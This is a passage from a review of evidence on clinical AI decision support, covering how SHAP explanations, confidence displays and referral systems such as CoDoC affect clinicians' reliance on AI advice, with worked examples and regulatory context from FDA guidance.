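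*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) analyses how the same 28 clinicians responded to the AI's confidence. When the AI's confidence was below 90%, they trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer. The paper also reports lower accuracy when confidence was high and suggests over-reliance as the reason, but its figures are too puzzling to support that conclusion. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when confidence was high and by 8.7 points when it was low, yet the paper calls only the smaller drop significant.

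A simple display can also influence recalls in practice. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) describes an American deployment that showed radiologists a result for each breast without marking any region. After its introduction, recall rates fell for cases the system classed as green and rose for cases classed as grey or mixed. The overall recall rate did not change significantly for 15 of the 20 radiologists, so a radiologist may recall different women even when their overall rate stays about the same.

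### When to reveal the score

Showing the score only after radiologists have made their own reading should keep it from influencing that reading, as in Fogliato and colleagues' study of veterinary radiologists. PRAIM's safety net appeared after the radiologist's reading, but its "normal" tags appeared before it.

Even when readers assess a mammogram before seeing the AI score, their later changes are not always careful. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated each mammogram before seeing the AI's result. When they changed a category, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so the result may have reassured them without prompting another look at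 the image.

Telling readers where advice comes from can also help them catch errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed boxes drawn by a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. When the first reader was the AI, they corrected an error in 19.1% of readings if they knew this and 13.6% if they did not, without any explanation of the boxes in either case. Most corrections removed false alarms, however, and the radiologists also dismissed 13 correct AI marks. Their final accuracy was lower after an AI first reader (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%) because the AI raised so many false alarms.

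The clearest recent comparison of when to show AI output comes from outside breast screening. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists counted brief awakenings in sleep recordings, with AI help either from the start or as a check afterwards. The later check improved the counts about four times as much, by the study's measure, and reduced under-counting by about 24 percentage points. Many participants still preferred to have the AI from the start because they thought it would make them faster and more confident.

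## Explaining risk predictions from electronic health records

Software calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from many entries in the health record, so a doctor who doubts a predicted 40% risk has no image to look at again, unlike a radiologist with a mammogram. The explanation is usually a set of feature attributions, shown as a ranked list of factors such as high lactate or low blood pressure. Many of these lists come from SHAP, probably the most widely used explanation method (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*).

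### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP takes the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction for a comparison group, and divides it among the model's inputs. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together.

Let *v(S)* be the model's average prediction when it knows only the inputs in the set *S* and the software fills in the others with values from the comparison group. With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is:

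**φᵢ = Σ over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]**

The second bracket is the change in the prediction from adding input *i* to the inputs the model already has. The first bracket weights these changes so that their sum is the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose a hypothetical sepsis model has two inputs, lactate and blood pressure. The patient has low blood pressure and high lactate, a possible sign that the tissues are short of oxygen.

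| What the model knows | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 10% |
| High lactate only | 20% |
| Low blood pressure only | 16% |
| Both | 40% |

Adding lactate first raises the predicted risk by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. Adding it second, after blood pressure, raises the risk by 24 points, from 16% to 40%. The Shapley value for lactate is the average, 17 points. Blood pressure adds 6 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 13. The two values add up to the 30-point difference between the average risk and this patient's.

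Separately, the two findings add 10 and 6 points. The other 14 points of the 30-point increase appear only when the patient has both. SHAP gives each finding half of the 14, so a clinician reading the list cannot tell that either finding would be much less worrying without the other. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* uses an extension called the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index for this reason. In this example, it would list 10, 6 and 14 separately.

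The number of possible sets grows from four with two inputs to more than a million with 20, so software usually estimates the values or uses a faster method designed for one type of model.

### What the numbers do not mean

*Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* describes its SHAP values as the change in the prediction if a term were removed from the medical record. Removing a term does not change the patient's health, so a value of 17 points for lactate does not mean that lactate caused the sepsis, or that lowering it would cut the patient's risk by 17 points. For the pneumonia models that rated asthmatics as low-risk, SHAP could correctly show asthma lowering the prediction, but a doctor who concluded that asthma itself lowers risk would be badly misled. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric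 Surgery* warns that its SHAP rankings are specific to the model and may change with the sample of patients.

The values also depend on the comparison group. Suppose the software compares the same patient with people in intensive care, where the average predicted risk is 30%. Knowing only the lactate raises it to 35%, knowing only the blood pressure raises it to 33%, and knowing both still gives 40%. Lactate now gets 6 points and blood pressure 4, although neither the patient nor the model has changed. A moderately raised lactate could even appear to increase the risk when the comparison is with patients on an ordinary ward and to reduce it when the comparison is with patients in intensive care.

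Correlated inputs cause a further problem, because the result depends on how the software fills in the inputs that the model has not yet been given. For example, a model might ignore blood pressure and give this patient a 40% risk because of the lactate alone. If the software fills in the missing lactate at random from the whole comparison group, blood pressure gets zero, which correctly reflects the model. But this method can create implausible patients, with combinations of results that were absent from the training data. If the software instead fills in lactate values typical of people with low blood pressure, adding the patient's blood pressure raises the average prediction from 10% to, say, 20%. Blood pressure then gets 5 points and lactate 25, so the list credits a factor that the model does not use. Both methods are called SHAP, and a bar chart on a ward computer seldom shows which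 one was used.

Clinicians may like charts of SHAP values without understanding the values. In the interview study *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff found the bars and colours quick to read, and one clinician said the top factor "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was.

### Whether explanations make doctors follow advice

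Several experiments have used the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It learned from the records of past intensive-care patients which treatments tended to precede survival. Experts disagree about the best doses, so these experiments measure how much doctors change their doses in response to the advice, not whether the new doses are better.

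Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe two drugs for 16 patients each. For each patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the most important factors. Compared with no advice, the AI's doses shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the AI's doses with the list of factors shifted them by 85 ml an hour. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than those who rated them as useless.

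The list may have made no difference because the dose alone had already persuaded everyone who could be persuaded. Some doctors also commented that the listed factors seemed physiologically implausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that this leaves designers with an awkward choice, because a model that finds patterns doctors cannot see will sometimes rely on factors that doctors find unconvincing.

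In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 American intensive-care clinicians to think aloud about four real cases. Each clinician worked through one case without AI, one with a written recommendation, one with a written recommendation and a SHAP chart, and one with a chart of alternative treatments. Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it included the SHAP chart than when it was text alone. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no advice.

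The recordings show why agreement hardly changed. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Two accepted at least part of its advice every time, and three either accepted a recommendation in full or overrode it. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, or by agreeing with the plan but waiting a couple of hours to see how the patient responded. Negotiating may be good judgement, but it can also produce a treatment that nobody has evaluated, since a trial of the full recommendation would not show what happens to patients who receive only part of it.

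Clinicians in this study also wanted to know why the AI Clinician recommended a particular treatment, which the SHAP chart did not explain. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a treatment for each group. The chart showed only why a patient belonged to a group, using a separate model trained to imitate the sorting. One participant could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, would favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. Eleven participants said they would rather gather more information at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid would help. For predictions from records, these bedside tests are the closest equivalent to looking at the image again, and they provide information the model does not have.

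Some explanations increase acceptance of AI advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before surgery, then reconsidered them after seeing the AI's result alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and a clinical explanation. Acceptance was highest with the clinical explanation. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), senior doctors averaged 0.34 with the result alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with both explanations. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, also found that advice had more influence when the system explained it.

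Part of the benefit may come from the wording. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) reports experiments in which the preferences of medical students and members of the public often depended more on an explanation's format than on its content. Participants tended to favour text over charts.

The blood-product experiment measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether the decisions were correct. If a doctor plans to order two units of blood and the AI mistakenly recommends six, moving 34% of the way towards the advice means ordering about 3.4 units, and moving 73% of the way means ordering about 4.9. If clinical explanations are as persuasive when the AI is wrong as when it is right, the display with the highest acceptance would do the most harm in these cases.

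### Whether explanations improve the decision

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for written cases. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each case as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. Each clinician made five choices alone and twelve with simulated AI advice, which recommended a best choice in eight cases and a poor one in four.

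The advice came with one of four displays. The first gave no explanation, and the second showed only a placebo statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The third listed four influential features of the patient's history, and the fourth gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
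|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians working alone scored 0.357, and only wrong advice with a list of features led to a significantly different score. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can worsen over-reliance, but the relevant comparison is with wrong advice that had no explanation, and the 95% intervals for those two scores overlap widely (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.250 to 0.345). The list clearly didn't protect clinicians from wrong advice, but it is uncertain whether it lowered their scores further. Among clinicians given wrong advice, those who also saw prescribing rules scored highest, perhaps because a psychiatrist can check a rule against the case, but that difference could also be due to chance.

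Under-reliance was an even larger problem. A clinician who always took the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, but clinicians using the advice averaged 0.356, no better than they did without it. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so participants could not learn how reliable the advice was, as they might with a single tool over several months. Participants were also nearly as confident when the advice was wrong, or when they had none, as when it was right.

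The hospital-admission study by Bergomi and colleagues had a more striking result, but it is harder to interpret. Ten clinicians in Pavia agreed with 86% of the predictions they saw, although the predictions were wrong for half of the patients. Each clinician reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients, with a prediction of whether the patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. For each case, they saw three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree, and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of probabilities linking the inputs.

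The 86% agreement rate covers correct and wrong predictions, in equal numbers. If the clinicians agreed with every correct prediction, they must have accepted 72% of the wrong ones (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 72% = 86%). If they rejected some correct predictions, they accepted even more of the wrong ones. They therefore caught at most 28% of the errors. The study had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations caused this. The clinicians also gave no opinion before seeing the AI's, and all the correct cases came first, which could have built up trust. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Comments from two clinicians who thought aloud suggest that many of the "wrong" cases were borderline, so a reasonable doctor might have agreed with the AI anyway.

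Clinicians preferred SHAP. The two who thought aloud spent the least time on it, about 17 seconds per case, and more than 30 on the decision tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the extra effort of reading the tree might encourage more critical thinking, but they could not test this because they asked for agreement only after participants had seen all three explanations.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a better result. It compared three AI displays with the Centor score, an established checklist for strep throat, so any difference from the checklist could come from the AI's prediction as well as its explanation. On one measure, participants recommended a confirmatory test for 30% of negative cases with the Centor score, 51% with AI and a list of features, 45% with AI and figures on its performance, and 40% with AI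 and examples. The three AI displays did not differ significantly.

### An insulin tool with edited explanations

The insulin study did test the advice separately from the explanation. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 recorded cases, and the researchers compared these with the doses chosen by a panel of three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it because the clinicians saw the same cases each time. Confidence rose across the three conditions, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. Less experienced clinicians became more accurate, while senior clinicians became more confident with little change in accuracy.

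In the ten cases where the researchers secretly shuffled the reasons, the benefit shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors. This suggests that clinicians were reading the explanations, not just feeling reassured by having them. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence. The researchers also left the AI's doses unchanged, so the test shows only how bad reasons affect the benefit of generally good advice. It doesn't cover bad advice presented with good reasons, which is the greater danger to patients.

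The team's method of building explanations adds to that danger. Standard SHAP gave blood glucose little importance for some insulin schedules, which the researchers took as a flaw in the explanation. They added constraints based on medical knowledge, including one to stop the explanation from emphasising missing records. Afterwards, the ten highest-ranked factors included 80.6% of those that experts considered most important, up from 58.6%. These constraints changed the explanation but not the model that calculates the dose. If that model does rely on missing records, the edited explanation would hide a shortcut that standard SHAP might have revealed. Doctors would find the explanation more sensible and be less likely to notice the fault.

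### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Written cases leave out the patient, the nurse and the monitor, all of which might help a doctor catch a bad recommendation. A team at Imperial College London included all three in a simulated intensive-care room, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Physicians examined the patient and chose doses, then saw invented AI advice and four kinds of explanation on a large screen. Some of the advised doses were unsafe, either far too high or far too low.

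Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* that 38 physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe AI recommendations, or 92% including those for which they asked for senior help. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. If 1% of a real tool's recommendations were unsafe and physicians reacted the same way, then in every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. The unsafe recommendations were for extreme doses, so physicians might catch fewer subtle errors.

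Eye-tracking glasses gave some indication of how physicians caught the errors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, had usable recordings from 19 of the physicians. Their eyes stopped on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the increase was on the recommendation. The explanations drew an average of 94 stops with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to detect a moderate effect. Festor and colleagues reported that physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often when the advice was unsafe.

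Most likely, the physicians compared the AI's dose with the one they had just chosen and saw that it was far off, which they could do without an explanation. They still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. However, every physician saw explanations, so neither paper can show how many unsafe doses they would have stopped without explanations.

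### What hospital use can show

Hospitals have used sepsis alerts for years. Sivaraman and colleagues report that clinicians at the hospitals that deployed one of them, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), came to accept it despite some initial ambivalence. They suggest that this was because developers could validate such alerts against known cases of sepsis, the alerts helped staff coordinate care without replacing their judgement, and clinicians who did not trust an alert could easily ignore it. The last reason makes acceptance a weak measure of success, since a hospital may keep an alert for years without complaint partly because many of its staff dismiss it.

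A better measure is whether clinicians open each alert, how soon they confirm or reject it, and whether treatment follows. However accurate the model is, an alert can help a patient only if clinicians act on it. Comparing deaths among patients whose doctors responded promptly with deaths among the rest would not isolate the effect of a prompt response, because prompt responses differ from late ones in other ways.

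Suppose 500 alerts go off on busy shifts, when 20% of the patients die, and 500 on quiet shifts, when 10% die. Doctors respond promptly to 30% of the alerts on busy shifts and 70% on quiet ones. Even if responding makes no difference, 13% of the patients with a prompt response will die, compared with 17% of the others. Researchers can adjust for staffing and for how ill patients were, but doctors also react to things the record does not contain, such as how a patient looks. A fair test of the alert would randomly assign which patients or wards have it.

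To separate the effect of an explanation from the effects of the model and the alert, a hospital would have to send every clinician the same alerts and randomly show or hide the list of factors. No hospital study of a prediction tool based on patient records appears to have done this. The insulin system has been in use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022, but the comparison with and without explanations used recorded cases. The outside tests of Epic's sepsis model measured the accuracy of its scores, not the effect of explaining them to clinicians.

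Such a trial would need to record more than deaths. The list of factors might let doctors dismiss redundant alerts in seconds, such as those that only reflect a colleague's antibiotic order. That would help on a ward with dozens of false alarms a day, but it would look like under-reliance if researchers counted only how often doctors accepted correct alerts.

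## Evidence on confidence displays and referral of uncertain cases

A hospital could show clinicians a model's confidence in each prediction, or withhold predictions when confidence is low, instead of listing the factors behind them. Showing confidence helps only if clinicians give more weight to high-confidence predictions and those predictions are right more often. The benefit of withholding predictions depends on how clinicians perform on the cases they must judge without one.

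### Endoscopists judging an AI's hesitation

In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues asked 21 endoscopists to diagnose 504 growths from short videos of real colonoscopies. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists watched the same videos with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The main question was whether each growth was an adenoma, which can develop into cancer.

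The AI displayed no confidence score, but its diagnosis could change or disappear from one moment to the next, and the endoscopists took a steady diagnosis as a sign of confidence. They judged its confidence well, as the AI was right 91% of the time when it seemed very confident to them and 67% when it seemed very unsure. Endoscopists who had first disagreed with the AI switched to its diagnosis 89% of the time when it seemed very confident and 28% when it seemed very unsure. Some of that difference may arise because people rate advice as more confident after deciding to follow it.

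The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% with the AI, although practice may have contributed because the AI-assisted assessments always came second. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, and wrong advice multiplied them by 0.54. An endoscopist who would be right 60% of the time alone would therefore be right about 84% of the time with correct advice and about 45% with wrong advice. Wrong advice harmed experts' performance more than novices', which Reverberi and colleagues attribute to experts' caution about dismissing a possible adenoma.

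### Overall accuracy, confidence and similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends telling physicians how well an AI has performed on past cases like the current one. The evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 272 American adults online, none of whom took part as clinicians. They guessed whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and job. Each participant made 40 guesses, either with an AI that was right 80% of the time or with no AI.

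| What participants saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and a confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy, and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, by one or two extra correct guesses in 40. Overall accuracy probably helped little because it was the same for every case, so participants could not use it to decide which predictions to doubt.

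Gurney and colleagues (2026) credit the similar-case figures and call them especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original results, however, an ordinary confidence score did at least as well, so the results do not support preferring the similar-case figures. The researchers arranged for half of the AI's errors to come with reassuring numbers. On those errors, participants who saw either similar-case figures or a confidence score followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction. The similar-case group followed it slightly less often than the confidence-score group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also learned the right answer after every guess, which doctors rarely do.

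### When people and AI find the same cases hard

A low confidence score is most useful when the clinician can do better than the AI on that case. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which confidence displays did not improve decisions because users also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found a similar pattern in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. When wrong AI guidance misled examiners, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's own assessment in these cases was often unstable.

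Displaying uncertainty may also make people reject more of an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a non-clinical study that included visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probabilities recovered from 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a language model's explanations. But they also agreed with fewer of its correct answers (75.8% against 84.2%). Neither display clearly improved accuracy over the prediction alone.

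Clinical tests of uncertainty displays are small. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the model's prediction and an uncertainty score in view. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty, so the score was misleading. No one classified the cells without a score for comparison.

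There is even less evidence that conformal prediction's lists of possible diagnoses help clinicians. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such lists with the labels that several experts had given each image of cervical cells. The lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones, which a clinician would need time to rule out. The study did not test whether the lists improved anyone's decisions.

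### How CoDoC decides what to refer

Google researchers built CoDoC, the best-known referral system, to work with existing diagnostic AI (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*). It needs only three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. It does not use the image or change the AI, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product.

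CoDoC learns which ranges of the AI's score to leave to clinicians. Take a mammography score low enough that the AI would clear the woman. Referring women with that score will catch some cancers but also cause some false alarms. If λ is the weight given to finding cancers, between 0 and 1, then:

**benefit of referral = λ × (share of all cancers that have this score and that clinicians detect) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who have this score and whom clinicians recall)**

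CoDoC refers the case if the benefit is positive. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a range of scores contains 4% of cancers and 3% of healthy women. If clinicians detect half of those cancers and recall a tenth of those healthy women, the benefit is 0.5 × 2% − 0.5 × 0.3%, which is positive, so CoDoC refers the women in this range. A lower range might contain 0.2% of cancers and 40% of healthy women. If clinicians detect half of those cancers and recall 2% of those healthy women, the benefit is negative, and CoDoC lets the AI clear the women. For scores at which the AI would recall the woman, referral helps when clinicians would dismiss a false alarm and harms when they would miss a cancer.

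When past records contain few cancers, many different cut-offs fit them equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the data across neighbouring scores. This worked better than Leibig and colleagues' threshold search when there were fewer than about 1,000 past cases, but the two methods gave nearly identical results with large datasets.

Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say that a few hundred examples are typically enough to train CoDoC. In the main British test, however, the researchers trained it on 12,169 examinations, including 243 cancers, and used another 48,586 to choose among versions. Establishing who had cancer may be the hardest part for a hospital, since the British test followed women for 39 months to do so.

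### Results on mammograms and chest films

The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within those 39 months.

| Method | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, referring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, referring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

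CoDoC kept cancer detection about the same when it referred cases to double reading, while reducing false alarms and cutting reading by two-thirds. False alarms fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, a drop of about a fifth, although the paper's headline figure is 25%. Dvijotham and colleagues also describe the version with one radiologist as more accurate than double reading. This version raised fewer false alarms but found fewer cancers, so people running a screening programme might not see it as an improvement.

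The tuberculosis evaluation used five commercial AI products and chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half for training and half for testing. The task was to decide who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC improved specificity for three products by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, with a radiologist reading roughly one X-ray in three or four. It did not help with the two most accurate products.

The researchers checked whether a better rule could have helped those two. They let the system learn up to ten score ranges from the test cases themselves, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still barely improved on the AI alone. Radiologists may have been right about some films that the AI got wrong, but the AI's scores did not indicate which ones. A hospital could run this check on its own records before paying for a referral system.

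*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to liver scarring and reports that radiologists would need to assess 74% to 92% fewer cases.

### What people do when the software defers

Dvijotham and Cemgil call the CoDoC research "purely theoretical" because it combined AI scores with opinions that clinicians had already recorded. The clinicians therefore never knew that software had referred a case to them. In practice, a radiologist who opens a referred film knows that the AI's reading was uncertain, and may look more carefully or become more inclined to suspect disease. The radiologist also no longer sees easy films mixed in with the difficult ones.

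*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) showed that telling people an AI has deferred a case to them can change their accuracy. In a non-clinical experiment, 198 people online judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI had deferred all 80 photographs, but participants were told this for only half of them. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image.

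Showing the AI's prediction on these photographs lowered accuracy overall. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to reach the AI's correct answers without seeing them, so showing those answers could help less. This supports hiding doubtful predictions rather than showing them with a warning.

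*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a randomised study of clinicians, had a less encouraging result. It used the same task as the Michigan heatmap experiment, judging whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was causing a patient's breathing failure. The 259 clinicians each saw three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of those predictions.

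| Treatment decisions on these predictions | Without AI | Harmful prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the diagnoses still on the screen may have come to mind more easily. A tool could avoid showing some diagnoses without the others by withholding all three predictions whenever one is uncertain, but the study did not test that.

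The referral system in this experiment was also better than any real one because it used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real tool would still show some confident errors. However, the unaided cases always came first, and Jabbour and colleagues compared each group with that baseline rather than with the other group. The rise in missed treatment was statistically significant, but the remaining drop in overall accuracy, from 62% to 55%, was not.

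Training might reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support software and by 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two increases was statistically significant.

### Workload and missed disease

In this invented example, 10,000 people have a screening test and 200 of them have the disease. Software scores each test from 0 to 100, clears everyone below a cut-off, and sends the rest to a clinician. The clinician normally detects 80% of the disease among the tests they read. The last column shows the results if this falls to 70% once they know that software selected the tests.

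| Cut-off | Tests read | Diseased patients cleared by software | Total missed at 80% detection | Total missed at 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 40 | not applicable |
| 10 | 5,000 | 10 | 48 | 67 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 20 | 56 | 74 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 40 | 72 | 88 |

With a cut-off of 10, the software clears ten people with the disease, but the clinician would have missed two of them anyway, so the total number of missed patients rises by eight. Each further increase in the cut-off saves fewer readings per extra missed patient. Moving from no cut-off to 10 saves 5,000 readings and adds eight missed patients, while moving from 20 to 30 saves 1,500 readings and adds 16.

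A simulation based on old records would predict 48 missed patients at a cut-off of 10. If clinicians' detection rate fell by 10 percentage points to 70%, the hospital would miss 67. This drop is hypothetical, but it is similar in size to the 11-point rise in missed treatment that Jabbour and colleagues observed.

The reduction in tests read also overstates the time saved, because the remaining tests are harder. Bondi and colleagues estimated that a difficult photograph takes five to ten seconds to check and an easy one takes one second. At those speeds, the 1% of photographs that their system deferred would account for roughly 5% to 9% of the total checking time. In the screening example, if the 3,000 tests above a cut-off of 20 take twice as long as the average test, the clinician saves 40% of the time, not 70%. Clinicians who read only hard cases may also lose practice in recognising normal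 ones.

### New scanners and different patients

A fixed cut-off can stop working if the scores shift. If a new scanner lowered every score in the example by 10 points, a cut-off of 20 would work as 30 did before. The clinician would read 1,500 tests instead of 3,000, and missed disease would rise from 56 patients to 72, even at 80% detection. The hospital would notice the lighter workload immediately and might welcome it, but the missed diagnoses could take years to emerge.

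Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from an American population that the AI had not learned from, and the AI was less accurate there. CoDoC still improved on both the AI and single radiologists, with 55% fewer human readings, but only after learning new score ranges from local patients. The main version used 8,783 local examinations, including 139 cancers, although the researchers also report gains with as few as 40 cases. The test does not show that a hospital can safely keep its old score ranges.

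Some groups of patients remain a problem even when the system is not moved to a new hospital. For British women over 70, the AI raised significantly more false alarms than radiologists did. CoDoC was not given the women's ages, but it referred more of them and recovered much of the lost accuracy. It still could not outperform the radiologists. A hospital that knows about such a weakness could send the whole group to radiologists, whatever the AI's confidence.

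## What regulators require and what device makers disclose

A hospital can send a group of patients straight to radiologists only if it knows that the AI does badly on that group, and what it can find out depends partly on the law. A rule could require manufacturers to explain each output, publish general information about the model, or prove that the model is accurate. American law comes closest to requiring such explanations from the makers of software that no regulator reviews. Regulators mainly want evidence of performance from the makers of reviewed devices.

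### Four tests for exemption in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016, Congress passed a law exempting decision support software that meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency interprets those criteria.

| Test | What the software must do | Example that fails |
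|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analysing medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns of repeated measurements | Software that measures a suspected nodule on a CT scan |
| 2 | Work with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline | Software that analyses glucose sensor readings every 30 minutes |
| 3 | Support a health professional's decision without directing it | An insulin dose calculator for patients |
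| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis for the advice, so that they do not mainly rely on it | Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram without showing what influenced the suggestion |

Software must pass all four tests to be exempt. Otherwise it remains a device, and its maker may need FDA permission to sell it.

### Reviewing the basis for the advice

For the fourth test, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, list its inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The description should cover the data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the software suits their patients. Besides this general information about the model, the FDA recommends showing relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data, and adds that it helps if clinicians can see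 how the software applied its logic to that patient.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software reads a woman's medical record, including the radiologist's report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and provides a summary of its performance. The software still fails the fourth test, partly because clinicians cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". The developer also says too little about the inputs and about whether the training and test data were independent.

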